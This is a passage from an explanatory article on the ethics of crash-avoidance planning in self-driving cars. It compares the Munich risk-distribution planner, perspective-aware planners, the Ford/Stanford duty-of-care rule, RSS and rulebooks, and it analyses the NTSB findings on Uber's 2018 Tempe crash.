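### When total risk and equality disagree

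In the next example, a car overtakes a cyclist while a lorry approaches in the other lane. The car has three possible trajectories, whose risks are invented and given in millionths. The last two columns add up the total-risk and equality costs, leaving out the other two costs. The "survey weights", which Geisslinger took from an online survey, are 0.53 for total risk and 0.12 for equality (the remaining 0.35 went to the worst-off).

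| Trajectory | Passenger's risk | Cyclist's risk | J_B | J_E | Cost with both weights at 1 | Cost with survey weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: close to the cyclist | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 2.07 |
| B: closer to the lorry | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2.12 |
| C: close to both | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.65 |

A has the lower total risk, but B spreads the risk more equally. The car takes B if w_E is more than a quarter of w_B, so it moves towards the lorry when the weights are equal. Under the survey weights it takes A by a narrow margin and stays near the cyclist.

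Trajectory C shows a problem with equality. It raises the passenger's risk fivefold compared with A without helping the cyclist, yet it has a lower cost when the weights are equal. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it can happen with any number of road users. Raising the safest person's risk by a small amount δ adds δ/n to the average risk but reduces the average gap by 2δ/n, so the cost falls whenever w_E is more than half of w_B. Equal weights meet this condition by a wide margin, but the survey weights do not meet it.

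In the earlier emergency, a car could brake towards two pedestrians (A), hit a barrier (B) or swerve towards a bystander on the pavement (C). Both principles also lead to the swerve, an answer that many people would reject. All three manoeuvres are far above any plausible R_max, so only J_risk counts. If we treat the invented probabilities of death as risks, the swerve again has the lowest total. It also has the smallest average gap, about 0.133, against 0.200 for the barrier and 0.198 for braking. If every collision is certain, the same probabilities are the harms, and the swerve also has the lowest maximum.

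All three principles therefore send the car towards the bystander, the one person who was safe, which Germany's Ethics Commission ruled out. Responsibility could change the result if the two pedestrians had broken a rule by stepping out. If the planner otherwise considered only total risk, it would have to discount their risk by more than about 52% before braking scored better than swerving, so the bystander's safety would depend on how heavily the software penalised the pedestrians for breaking the rule.

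### What happened in 2,000 simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner on 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic scenes for simulation. The scenes cover cities, country roads and motorways in the United States, Europe and China. Some come from recordings of real traffic, and researchers designed others to be dangerous. They compared the planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. For this test they weighted the principles equally but left out responsibility, because the other vehicles followed fixed paths and could not act to avoid a crash.

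Most risks were close to zero under all three planners, so the group compared the 100 highest for each. The standard planner produced the highest risks for everyone. The Munich planner and the selfish one put the car at similar risk, but the Munich planner put vulnerable road users at much less risk. It moved risk from pedestrians and cyclists to the car, and their risk fell by more than the car's rose.

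The difference was smaller in the accidents themselves. Across all the simulated collisions, road users outside the car suffered about as much total harm under the Munich planner as under the selfish one. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to errors in the risk model and the small number of accidents.

Geisslinger later repeated the test with the survey weights and also ran each principle alone. The table gives the total harm in each run. Since H is a probability of serious injury, a total of 15 means roughly 15 expected serious injuries. The column for other road users is the harm to everyone outside the car minus the harm to pedestrians and cyclists.

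| Planner | The car | Pedestrians and cyclists | Other road users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |
| All three, survey weights | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |

The combined planner more than halved harm to pedestrians and cyclists compared with the selfish one, from 3.41 to 1.50. But harm to the car's own passengers rose by 0.51, and harm to other road users, mostly people in other vehicles, rose by 1.07, so most of the added harm fell on third parties. Overall harm fell by only 0.33, or about 2%, which could easily be chance with so few accidents. The car's average risk was also about 50% higher than under the selfish planner, a larger increase than the 100 highest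 risks suggest.

Equality alone protected pedestrians and cyclists best, but largely by making the car less safe. Compared with minimising total risk, it reduced harm to them by 0.69 but increased harm to the car by 5.42. The worst-off principle did badly even for the people it should help most. It leaves out probability, so a planner following it will accept a likely crash to avoid a slightly worse one that would almost never happen.

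The limit on risk affected overall safety more than the choice between the selfish and the combined planner did. With R_max at one in 100,000, total harm under the combined planner fell by about 21%, from 15.21 to 12.00, and each group's share hardly changed.

The choice of principle would be hard to notice on a single drive, and its effect, like that of a bull bar, shows up mostly in accident statistics. Geisslinger found that the planners' trajectories usually looked nearly the same, although in a few scenarios two principles led to positions more than 15 metres apart.

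The software is also still too slow for a real car. On one core of a laptop processor, it takes about 2.7 milliseconds to generate and assess each trajectory, or nearly 0.7 seconds for 250, but the car needs a new plan every 0.1 seconds. Almost all the extra time is spent calculating risks rather than applying the ethical formula. Geisslinger expects that assessing many trajectories at once would solve this.

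### Can the principles be combined at all?

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) responded to the Munich paper in the same journal with *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, Kirchmair and Paulo object that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles directly oppose each other in certain situations.

The first criticism applies easily to the worst-off cost. Rawls wanted the basic institutions of a society to work for its worst-off members. He warned against applying the idea to small decisions, such as how a doctor should treat patients, and a two-second driving plan is a very small decision.

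The cyclist example shows that the principles can conflict. Medical ethicists have argued over a similar problem for decades, and Kirchmair and Paulo cite books from both sides. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed a short list of principles for doctors, including doing no harm and respecting the patient's wishes. Bernard Gert, Charles Culver and Danner Clouser replied that such a list is little help when two of its principles conflict.

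Geisslinger, whose dissertation followed a few months later, treats the conflicts as a reason to combine the principles, because each one alone leads to absurd choices. For instance, a planner that considered only equality would choose the certainty of the greatest possible harm to two people over a 10% chance of a slight injury to one and no risk to the other, because the first option is perfectly equal. Geisslinger offers the planner as an improvement on existing software but doesn't claim it is right in every case.

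A weighted sum always produces a choice, so this is a fair answer to the worry that the planner might get stuck, but it does not explain why the weights should be what they are. Geisslinger's weights came from 247 people who answered nine online questions, each about two ways of dividing risk between two strangers. About 80% were men, and most were German. Their answers varied widely, and Geisslinger admits that averaging them gives a compromise rather than a consensus.

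For 80.6% of participants, some set of weights fitted all nine answers, compared with about 7% if people had answered at random. This is good evidence that people can weigh these three principles against each other. But the questions described the strangers only by their probability of a collision and the harm it would do, so participants could not show that they cared who had caused the danger, or whether one of the strangers had been safe to begin with.

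### Risk from the other driver's seat

Tolksdorf and colleagues start from a different problem, which is that the same manoeuvre can be riskier from one road user's perspective than from another's. Suppose a self-driving car overtakes a slower vehicle through that vehicle's blind spot and pulls in ahead. The self-driving car's estimate of the risk is low because it can track the other vehicle and follows its own plan. The other driver may not know that the car is there and is less able to predict the manoeuvre, so it is riskier from that driver's perspective.

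They argue that the Munich planner misses two asymmetries, in how badly each side would be hurt and in how well each can predict the other. The first criticism goes too far, since the Munich harm model predicts very different harm to a pedestrian and a passenger in the same crash. The second is correct, because the planner uses only the car's uncertainty about other road users.

The new planner calculates two risks for every other road user o. R(car ← o) is the expected severity of a collision for the car, given how uncertain the car's prediction of o is. R(o ← car) is the expected severity for o, given how uncertain o probably is about the car. The planner can then use one of three costs:

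egoistic: J_e = (w / N) × Σ γ(t) R(car ← o, t)

altruistic: J_a = (w / N) × Σ γ(t) R(o ← car, t)

collective: J_c = (J_e + J_a) / 2

The sums run over all N other road users and every moment t in the next two seconds. The factor γ weights each moment, and w weights risk relative to keeping to the route and the target speed.

The altruistic planner gives the passenger a weight of 0, the collective planner gives the passenger a weight of 1, and the egoistic planner gives no weight to anyone but the passenger. In the earlier emergency, the altruistic car would therefore hit the barrier, the collective car would swerve, and the egoistic car would brake.

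The group simulated 683 CommonRoad scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 where lanes merge and 65 on a US highway. They ran each scenario once with the egoistic planner and three times with each of the other two, at low, moderate and high levels of uncertainty about the car.

At one T-junction, the egoistic car turned left before another vehicle arrived, while the collective and altruistic cars let that vehicle pass first. In a merging scenario, the collective car accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict it well, but slowed down and took a larger gap further back when they couldn't.

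Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective one increased the car's own risk cost by 7.5% to 8.7% and reduced the risk cost for each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. The overall risk cost was the same or lower at every level of uncertainty, and it fell most when other drivers could predict the car well. Four-fifths of the scenarios were T-junctions, so these averages mainly describe a car waiting to turn.

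The group used the same risk formulas to choose the car's movements and to score them, so a planner that minimises collective risk ought to score well on collective risk. The result therefore does not prove that the collective planner is safer. The size of the trade-off is more informative than the ranking, because it suggests that a car can make other people noticeably safer while adding only modestly to its passenger's risk.

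People may be willing to accept such a trade. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) reports a representative survey in Germany that showed participants ordinary traffic situations and asked how a self-driving car should move. Participants accepted some risk to themselves for the benefit of other road users. Tolksdorf and colleagues cite this as evidence that the collective planner drives like a human, although the survey measured what people wanted from self-driving cars, not how people themselves drive. The result fits the earlier finding that people approve of life-saving cars. The sacrifice may be easier to accept here because it is a slightly higher risk instead of certain death.

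### Why the altruistic planner did worst

The car that considers only other people produced the highest overall risk of the three, because it put its own passenger in much more danger and did not consistently make others much safer than the collective planner did.

An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose one option gives the passenger a risk of 4 and everyone else a risk of 10, a second gives 5 and 8, and a third gives 15 and 7. The egoistic planner picks the first option, for a total risk of 14, and the collective planner picks the second, for a total of 13. The altruistic planner gives the passenger's risk no weight, so it picks the third, for a total of 22. Compared with the second option, this adds 10 to the passenger's risk and takes only 1 off everyone else's.

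Uncertainty makes this worse. When other drivers can predict the car well, the altruistic planner treats it as nearly harmless to them, even at close range. The car may still be unable to predict what those drivers will do, but the altruistic planner leaves that danger out of its calculation. In the merging scenarios with low uncertainty, the altruistic car stayed an average of 7.8 metres from the nearest vehicle, compared with 9.3 metres for the egoistic car.

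At the T-junctions, the altruistic car travelled a shorter distance than the egoistic one but was still closer to other vehicles on average. An altruistic objective can therefore keep a car in a dangerous place for longer. This is a good practical reason not to rank passengers below other people, even though the German ordinance doesn't expressly forbid it.

### Traffic that does not react

In both simulations, the other road users follow fixed paths whatever the car does. The planners are easy to compare because they face the same traffic, but this also creates accidents that would be unlikely on a real road, such as a vehicle driving slowly into the back of the car after it stops. Geisslinger found that tightening the limit R_max from one in 100,000 to one in a million increased total harm from 12.00 to 12.73, and suspects that slowing down or stopping is dangerous when nobody else will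 brake. On a real road, the stricter limit might have prevented accidents or left the car unable to move.

Simulating traffic on fixed paths can also make courtesy look better or worse than it is. A driver approaching a T-junction might slow down for a car that pulls out, which would make the egoistic turn less dangerous than it appears in the simulation. If the car waits, the driver behind it might become impatient and overtake. In Wongpiromsarn's example, pedestrians took gentle braking as an invitation to cross, which simulated pedestrians on fixed paths cannot do.

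These tests also cannot show what people would learn over months of sharing the road with such cars. If pedestrians find that a car always stops for them, some may step out without looking. Geisslinger and colleagues included the principle of responsibility partly to discourage this, but it is the only principle their simulation could not test.

The second planner depends even more on how people behave, because it has to estimate what other drivers expect the car to do. Tolksdorf and colleagues set the uncertainty by hand, at the same level for every road user in a scenario. They say models for estimating it are still at an early stage. If a real car overestimated how well a driver had seen it, the collective planner would send the car into the narrow gap when it should have waited.

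## The Ford and Stanford rule: do not move the danger to someone uninvolved

The planner from Munich and the one from Tolksdorf and colleagues both estimate how much danger each person is in and compare the results. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a car that follows two rules instead. It obeys traffic law unless it has to break the law to avoid a collision, and it never avoids one collision by endangering someone who had no part in it. The group included Chris Gerdes, a mechanical engineer at Stanford University, and colleagues at the carmaker Ford.

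Ford's policy is always to follow the law. In *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), an interview from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Gerdes says the group wanted to know whether that policy should apply to automated driving, and when a car might ethically break a traffic rule.

### What the rule requires

The first principle is that the car owes every road user a duty of care and may not breach its duty to one in order to resolve a conflict with another. The second allows the car to break a traffic rule if a collision is imminent, no lawful manoeuvre would avoid the collision, obeying would do more harm, and breaking the rule breaches no duty to anyone else. Otherwise the car obeys every explicit rule, including speed limits that human drivers routinely ignore. Where a rule is vague, the car may use a reading that keeps traffic moving, such as treating a double-parked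 van as an obstruction it can drive around.

The permission to break rules comes from the legal defence of necessity. Florida's version requires, among other things, that the danger be real and imminent, that there be no other reasonable way to avoid it, and that the harm avoided outweigh the harm caused. D'Amato and colleagues simplify this last condition by counting any collision as harm, regardless of severity, so the car only has to predict whether a collision will happen.

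For the software, they draw three zones around the car. If other people stay outside the widest zone, the car can respond to them without an uncomfortable manoeuvre. The middle zone marks the smallest distance that satisfies the duty of care, given the speed, the road surface and the type of road user. The innermost is the car's own outline plus a margin for sensor error. Anyone who enters the middle zone, or whom the planner expects to enter it, is an "imminent hazard". If the planner predicts a collision, it works down this list until it finds a trajectory that it can carry out:

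1. Avoid the collision, keep the proper distance from everyone and obey traffic law.
2. Avoid the collision and obey traffic law, but pass closer than usual to the hazard.
3. Avoid the collision by breaking traffic law, keep the proper distance from everyone else, and finish either back within the law or in a safe state.
4. Brake and steer as hard as possible to soften the collision, still keeping the proper distance from everyone else.

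If the sensors fail after the planner has predicted a collision, it must assume that the hazard is still there.

In January 2023, Gerdes said that Ford was using this work to write requirements for automated vehicles. A few months earlier, Ford had stopped funding Argo AI, which was developing driverless technology for Ford, and turned to driver assistance.

### The cyclist, the barrier and the bystander

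A cyclist veers into the car's lane on a two-lane road with a double yellow line, too close for the car to stop. If the opposite lane is empty, the car crosses the line, passes the cyclist and returns. If an oncoming vehicle would come too close, the car stays in its lane and brakes as hard as it can, even if it will still hit the cyclist. It does this even if the people in the oncoming vehicle would be more likely to survive a crash than the cyclist.

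In the earlier emergency with the barrier and the pavement, the rule excludes swerving onto the pavement because the bystander there is uninvolved. It also excludes hitting the barrier, because that would be another collision, and D'Amato and colleagues forbid bringing new objects as well as new people into the middle zone. The car therefore brakes, which leads to 0.61 expected deaths, the most of the three options. If the pavement were empty and the car could stop there safely, it would leave the road.

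### What it means for passengers

Braking leaves the passenger with a 0.01 chance of dying, the same as in an absolutely passenger-first car. The two designs differ when the danger comes towards the passenger. In an example with invented probabilities, a lorry crosses the centre line. The passenger has a 0.50 chance of dying if the car brakes in its lane and a 0.05 chance if it swerves onto the pavement, where a pedestrian would then have a 0.20 chance of dying. A passenger-first car swerves. A life-saving car also swerves, because that reduces the expected deaths from 0.50 to 0.25, leaving out the lorry driver. The Ford car brakes, which makes its passenger ten times as likely to die as swerving would.

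A case from the philosopher Patrick Lin, in the World Economic Forum's *How self-driving cars can crash ethically* (2016), puts the passenger in a similar position. A couch falls off a truck on a Los Angeles freeway, and a second truck is following too closely for the car to brake safely. An SUV on the left could probably withstand an impact, but a saloon car on the right might not. Lin asks which one the car should hit. Under the Ford rule it may hit neither, so it has to brake or strike the couch, and its passenger takes the risk despite having done nothing wrong.

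D'Amato and colleagues say the duty of care covers "each road user", but they do not explain whether that includes the people in the car. Gerdes told Stanford HAI that a car sacrificing its passengers to save a larger number of people "seems unpalatable". The rule forbids this in the barrier case, but it also forbids the car from saving its passengers by moving the danger to a stranger.

### Why not minimise expected harm?

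D'Amato and colleagues credit the harm-minimising approach to Noah Goodall's *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, first published in 2014. Goodall himself was more cautious. He argued that there is no obvious way to encode human ethics in a computer, and proposed an incremental approach that combines several methods.

One reason not to program a car to minimise harm is that it cannot predict injuries well enough. Gerdes points out that nobody knows how the other road users will react or what a particular impact will do to them. The Ford rule needs less information, because it is easier to predict whether two vehicles will touch than who will survive. But before crossing the centre line, the car still has to judge correctly that the other lane is clear.

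Gerdes also expects that a manufacturer whose car killed one person to save five would probably face significant liability. This is a strong commercial reason for the rule but a weaker moral one. The law is also less one-sided than the rule. Florida's test depends on which harm is greater, and D'Amato and colleagues concede that the necessity defence gives some support to arguments from the greater good, though they chose to leave out the comparison of harms.

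The third reason is the helmet problem. In *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, a chapter of *Autonomes Fahren*, Lin imagines a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. A harm-minimising car would aim at the helmeted rider, who is more likely to survive. Lin objects that this penalises people for being responsible and may encourage them to ride without helmets. Similarly, drivers might avoid makes of car known for safety if those became the preferred targets. Goodall has also used the helmet case to argue against a car whose only objective is to maximise safety.

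The unfairness is hard to deny, but the effect on helmet use is an argument against scoring each crash separately, not against trying to save lives. Suppose a helmet cuts a rider's chance of dying in a crash from 0.5 to 0.3. Each time a car hits a rider with a helmet instead of one without, it saves 0.2 of a life on average. Each ordinary crash in which a rider has no helmet because of this policy loses 0.2 of a life. The policy therefore loses lives overall if those ordinary crashes outnumber the ones in which a car chooses between riders. A designer who wanted to save the most lives would compare whole policies, and might well tell the car to ignore helmets. However, few riders would probably change their habits because of such a rare event.

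### What the rule can cost

The most serious objection to the Ford rule is that it sets no limit on how many people may die to keep one person out of danger. With ten pedestrians in the road instead of two, braking leads to 3.01 expected deaths and swerving still leads to 0.30, but the rule requires the car to brake. The rule also applies regardless of how severe each harm is, so a car that could miss a cyclist by scraping the door of a vehicle in the next lane would have to hit the cyclist.

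D'Amato and colleagues accept that their principles "do not guarantee optimal outcomes". In return, the car keeps the crash from spreading, and people who follow the rules of the road can rely on it not to turn towards them. They also cite Thomson's 1985 paper on the trolley problem for the view that saving more lives does not justify violating someone's rights. That paper is weaker support than it sounds because, as Hölzer notes, Thomson thought at the time that a bystander may divert the trolley from five people towards one, and only later abandoned that view.

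It is also unclear how much existing law can settle. The duty of care was developed for human drivers, who have no time to compare risks in the last half second before a crash. If a court excuses a human for not comparing them, that does not establish that a machine able to do so should ignore the result.

The rule still requires some comparison of risks. Goodall argues in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* that even simple manoeuvres require a decision about how much risk to the car and to others is acceptable. Under the Ford rule, designers make much of that decision when they set the size of the middle zone. If the car may pass a cyclist at 1 metre but not at 0.9, its designers have accepted the danger at 1 metre, and they could choose a different distance for pedestrians or lorries.

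Gerdes describes the approach as resolving the conflict with the person who created it, but that person can be hard to identify in an instant. If a van forces a cyclist into the car's lane, the van driver is to blame, even though the cyclist is the one in front of the car. The planner avoids this difficulty by defining a hazard by its position, so it does not have to put a number on blame, unlike the Munich planner, which does so in its responsibility term. But the argument that whoever created the danger should bear it then covers fewer cases. It is hard to apply to people whom the car endangers through its own mistake, yet the definition counts them as hazards too.

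Hölzer points out that 53.1% of participants in Bigman and Gray's research preferred to spare people who were obeying the law, even when they could choose equal treatment. This supports Gerdes's description of the rule more than the planner's definition of a hazard.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The following-distance formula from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues is part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model that is similar to the Ford rule. RSS formalises five instructions: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on your right of way, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

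When the gap is shorter than the formula's distance, it counts as dangerous, and the rear car may accelerate only during its response time. It must then brake at a set minimum rate until the gap is safe again. The formula's distance includes room for both, so the rear car cannot hit the one in front unless that car brakes harder than assumed or reverses. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the argument to sideways movement and prove that cars would never collide if they all responded this way. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the lengthwise part with a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

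Intel's *Parameter Discussion* suggests starting values for the formula of 1 second for response time, 3.5 metres per second squared for acceleration, and braking rates of 4 metres per second squared for the rear car and 8 for the front car. If both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, the rear car covers up to 15.6 metres while reacting and 37.8 while braking, and the front car covers 12.1 metres before it stops. The safe distance is therefore about 41 metres.

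The usual rule in Germany is to leave a gap in metres equal to half the speed in km/h, which is 25 metres here. Most of the difference comes from the formula's assumption that the rear car might accelerate while it is reacting. Without that assumption, the formula gives about 26 metres.

For cars heading towards each other, RSS adds the stopping distances of both. With Intel's values, including 2 seconds for a human driver to respond, a self-driving car in the wrong lane needs a gap of about 161 metres when both vehicles are travelling at 50 km/h. This could be too cautious in an emergency. If the oncoming vehicle is 120 metres away and passing the cyclist takes two seconds, the two vehicles get only about 56 metres closer, so there is room to pass. A car that required the full 161 metres would stay in its lane and hit the cyclist. D'Amato and colleagues make the general point that the RSS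 following distance is much longer than the law requires and that an oversized zone can take away a car's escape route.

RSS guarantees only that the car is not to blame, so people can still get hurt. If a pedestrian walks onto a crossing against a red light, too close for the car to stop, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues hold that the car is not responsible. Gerdes notes that RSS has no explicit instructions for an unavoidable collision, even though the car will still do something.

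RSS has spread further than the Ford principles. Intel, which bought Mobileye in 2017, released an open-source version and lists the Apollo driving platform and the CARLA simulator among the systems that use it. However, Intel's *ad-rss-lib Realization* notes that this version does not yet include evasive manoeuvres, so it lacks the part most like the Ford rule. Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety Gains Traction Worldwide* describes how RSS contributed to work on an industry standard, IEEE 2846, which appeared in 2022. In June 2026, Mobileye's *MaaS and robotaxis at scale* named RSS as one of two safety frameworks that its robotaxi technology is built on. The company plans to run about 17,000 robotaxis of its own within five years of its first fleet, according to Autonomous Vehicle International.

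### Rulebooks

Censi and colleagues worked through both versions of the Ford case in 2019, with an obstacle in place of the cyclist. Their car cannot stop in time, but the rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing a double line, so the car crosses the line. When an oncoming vehicle blocks that route, the car stays in its lane, as it did in nuTonomy's test once avoiding fault ranked above reducing the force of the crash.

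A rulebook can also decide cases that the Ford principles leave open. In the earlier case of two pedestrians on the left of the road and one on the right, all three are hazards, so the ban on involving anyone else does not help the car choose between them. Under a rule based on the energy transferred to human bodies, the car would normally steer towards the one on the right.

The rulebook does not have to rank every rule against every other. For example, a car passing a parked vehicle may have to choose between leaving a wide gap and staying in its lane. If the rulebook does not rank these goals, the developer can decide. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, it breaks a higher rule less badly. A regulator could therefore fix the order of the rules on collisions and let manufacturers add lower-ranked rules, which cannot reverse any choice the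 higher rules have made.

D'Amato and colleagues list rulebooks as the approach of Motional, nuTonomy's successor, and consider them a straightforward way to program a legal hierarchy. Wongpiromsarn, who worked on the 2019 paper, has since added the risk thresholds described earlier.

### Braking by default

Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, thinks cars should brake by default in every crash scenario until they can manage the uncertainties of swerving or leaving the road. A swerve requires the car to predict how everyone nearby will react, including people it has not detected. Leaving the road adds obstacles, changes of surface and the risk of rolling over.

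He finds support in UN Regulation No. 157. The regulation prohibits a swerve that causes another collision or forces a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard. It also requires the swerve to be at least as safe as braking for the car's occupants and other road users. In the earlier emergency, these conditions rule out both the pavement and the barrier, since hitting the barrier is worse for the passenger than braking.

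Hölzer's proposal differs from the Ford rule mainly when the car seems to have a clear path around the danger. If a cyclist is ahead and the next lane looks empty, the Ford car swerves, while Hölzer's car brakes unless it can reliably estimate the extra risk of swerving. Braking is safer if the sensors have missed a motorcycle in that lane, but worse for the cyclist if the lane is empty.

A car that only braked could cause legal trouble in California. Under the state's jury instructions, quoted by D'Amato and colleagues, ordinary care includes swerving as well as braking if that would be a reasonable way to avoid a collision. Hölzer's default allows this, but a manufacturer would have to show that its car could recognise when swerving was reasonable.

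## The Uber crash of 2018 and the Cruise crash of 2023: when the programmed goal was the wrong one

The Ford rule and Hölzer's proposal both depend on a car braking hard when it cannot avoid a collision. An Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, did not brake hard on the night of 18 March 2018. Its software placed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across the road, directly in the car's path 1.2 seconds before the car hit and killed her. In October 2023, a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath.

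The Uber and Cruise cars were both following simpler goals that their engineers had good reasons to program, rather than choosing between passengers and other people. The Uber car carried only a safety driver, an employee who was supposed to take over in an emergency, and the Cruise car was empty.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents for the US government, reconstructed the Tempe crash from the car's records. The car was a Volvo SUV with a driving system that Uber was developing. The times and speeds in the table come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

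| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the software classified Herzberg | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | 45 | An unknown object, standing still | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object, standing still or moving along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | 45 | A bicycle, first standing still, then moving along the next lane | None |
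| 1.5 | 44 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | Can no longer steer around it; withholds braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 | | Safety driver takes the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h), and the safety driver braked 0.7 seconds later. The car had already slowed by a few miles per hour, but mainly because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

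### Why the car did not brake hard

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take more than 7 metres per second squared of braking, or a jerk of more than 5 metres per second cubed. Jerk is the rate at which braking builds up, which people in the car feel as a lurch. Tempe police found that the car could have braked at an average of about 9 metres per second squared on that road, so the software left some of the car's braking power unused.

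In an emergency, the software began what Uber called action suppression. It withheld braking for one second, or until the safety driver took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* says the software alerted the driver at the same time, but the NTSB found that the alert came only at the end of that second.

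If the danger remained after that second, the software calculated whether braking within its limits would prevent the collision. If so, it braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it sounded the alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the collision less severe.

These rules worked badly together. A hazard that already requires more braking than the limits allow will normally require even more a second later, because the car is closer. After the pause, the car could therefore brake hard only if the danger had eased, for instance because the pedestrian had moved on. The limits were a constraint in the sense used earlier, and because of them the car could do almost nothing in the worst emergencies.

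Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced action suppression because of false alarms, in which the software detected a hazard that did not exist and might make an extreme manoeuvre in response. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, reported by the Los Angeles Times (2018), emergency braking was restricted "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior." Two anonymous Uber sources told The Information that the company had made emergency braking less sensitive to unidentified objects, Streetsblog USA (2018) reported. The journalist Timothy Lee, quoted in the same article, explained that a more cautious car is safer but brakes unnecessarily more often, which makes the ride less comfortable.

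The evidence for comfort as a motive is weaker than the evidence for false alarms, because Uber had stopped carrying passengers in its test cars in November 2017. However, NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* says the system was designed to keep the car moving smoothly in ordinary driving, and a limit on jerk mostly benefits the people inside. Needless braking can also be dangerous. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars while they were driving themselves, another vehicle hit the Uber car from behind, though not necessarily because the Uber car had braked needlessly.

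An invented example shows how many false alarms it would take to justify waiting. Suppose a hard stop saves 0.3 lives on average if the hazard is real, and costs 0.0003 lives if it is not, because someone behind may crash into the car. If p is the probability that the hazard is real, the car should brake immediately when

p × 0.3 > (1 − p) × 0.0003

which is true whenever p is above about one in 1,000. A designer who counted only lives would accept nearly a thousand needless stops for each real one. Nobody would want to ride in such a car, or drive behind it, so there is a real conflict between safety and a usable service. But Uber could also have tested its cars at lower speeds until the false alarms became rarer. From 43 mph, a car braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 27 metres to stop, but from 25 mph it needs about 9.

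False alarms are a much weaker reason for the software not braking hard after the pause, when it had already classified Herzberg as a bicycle in the car's path for a full second. The NTSB accepted that a short pause might be technically reasonable in a system under development, but concluded that withholding emergency braking because a crash was unavoidable made the tests more dangerous.

These settings also shifted danger from people in the car and those driving behind it to pedestrians. Needless stops mostly endanger the first group, so software that brakes less readily to avoid them protects that group but misses more of the stops that pedestrians depend on. This can happen even if nobody decided that passengers matter more.

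### Recognition, supervision and braking

The braking rules mattered only because the software had recognised the danger so late. It could identify pedestrians, but its designers had not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Whenever it changed its classification of Herzberg, it also discarded her earlier positions, so it never detected that she was walking steadily across the road. Uber could have foreseen this problem, because its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and it trained its safety drivers to deal with jaywalkers.

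The safety driver could also have prevented the crash. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down for five of the last six seconds. In a re-enactment under the same lighting, a police officer driving the car could see a person in similar dark clothes from 637 feet (194 metres) away. The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and its poor supervision of drivers among the contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there, which drugs may have influenced. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one the previous autumn.

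The next table compares what might have happened if one part of the system had been different. The first two results come from simulations by Uber and Volvo. The last two are rough calculations based on the NTSB's speeds. They assume that the car starts to brake 1.2 seconds before the original impact and that Herzberg is still in its path.

| Change | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Uber's improved software of September 2018 | No collision, because braking starts more than 4 seconds before the original impact |
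| Volvo's own emergency braking left on | No collision in 17 of 20 variations, and an impact below 10 mph in the other three |
| No one-second pause, same braking limits | Impact at about 35 mph |
| No pause, and jerk limit raised from 5 to 20 | Impact at about 23 mph |

Action suppression received most of the attention, but removing it alone would have lowered the impact speed by only about 4 mph. With a jerk limit of 5, the brakes take 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum, and the car had 1.2 seconds left. Without action suppression and with the higher jerk limit, the car would have hit Herzberg with about a third of the energy.

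Volvo's braking system was standard on this model, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo's simulation assumed perfect sensors, which favours its product. But when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, replicated the crash on a closed course with the same model, the car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

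### Twenty feet in San Francisco

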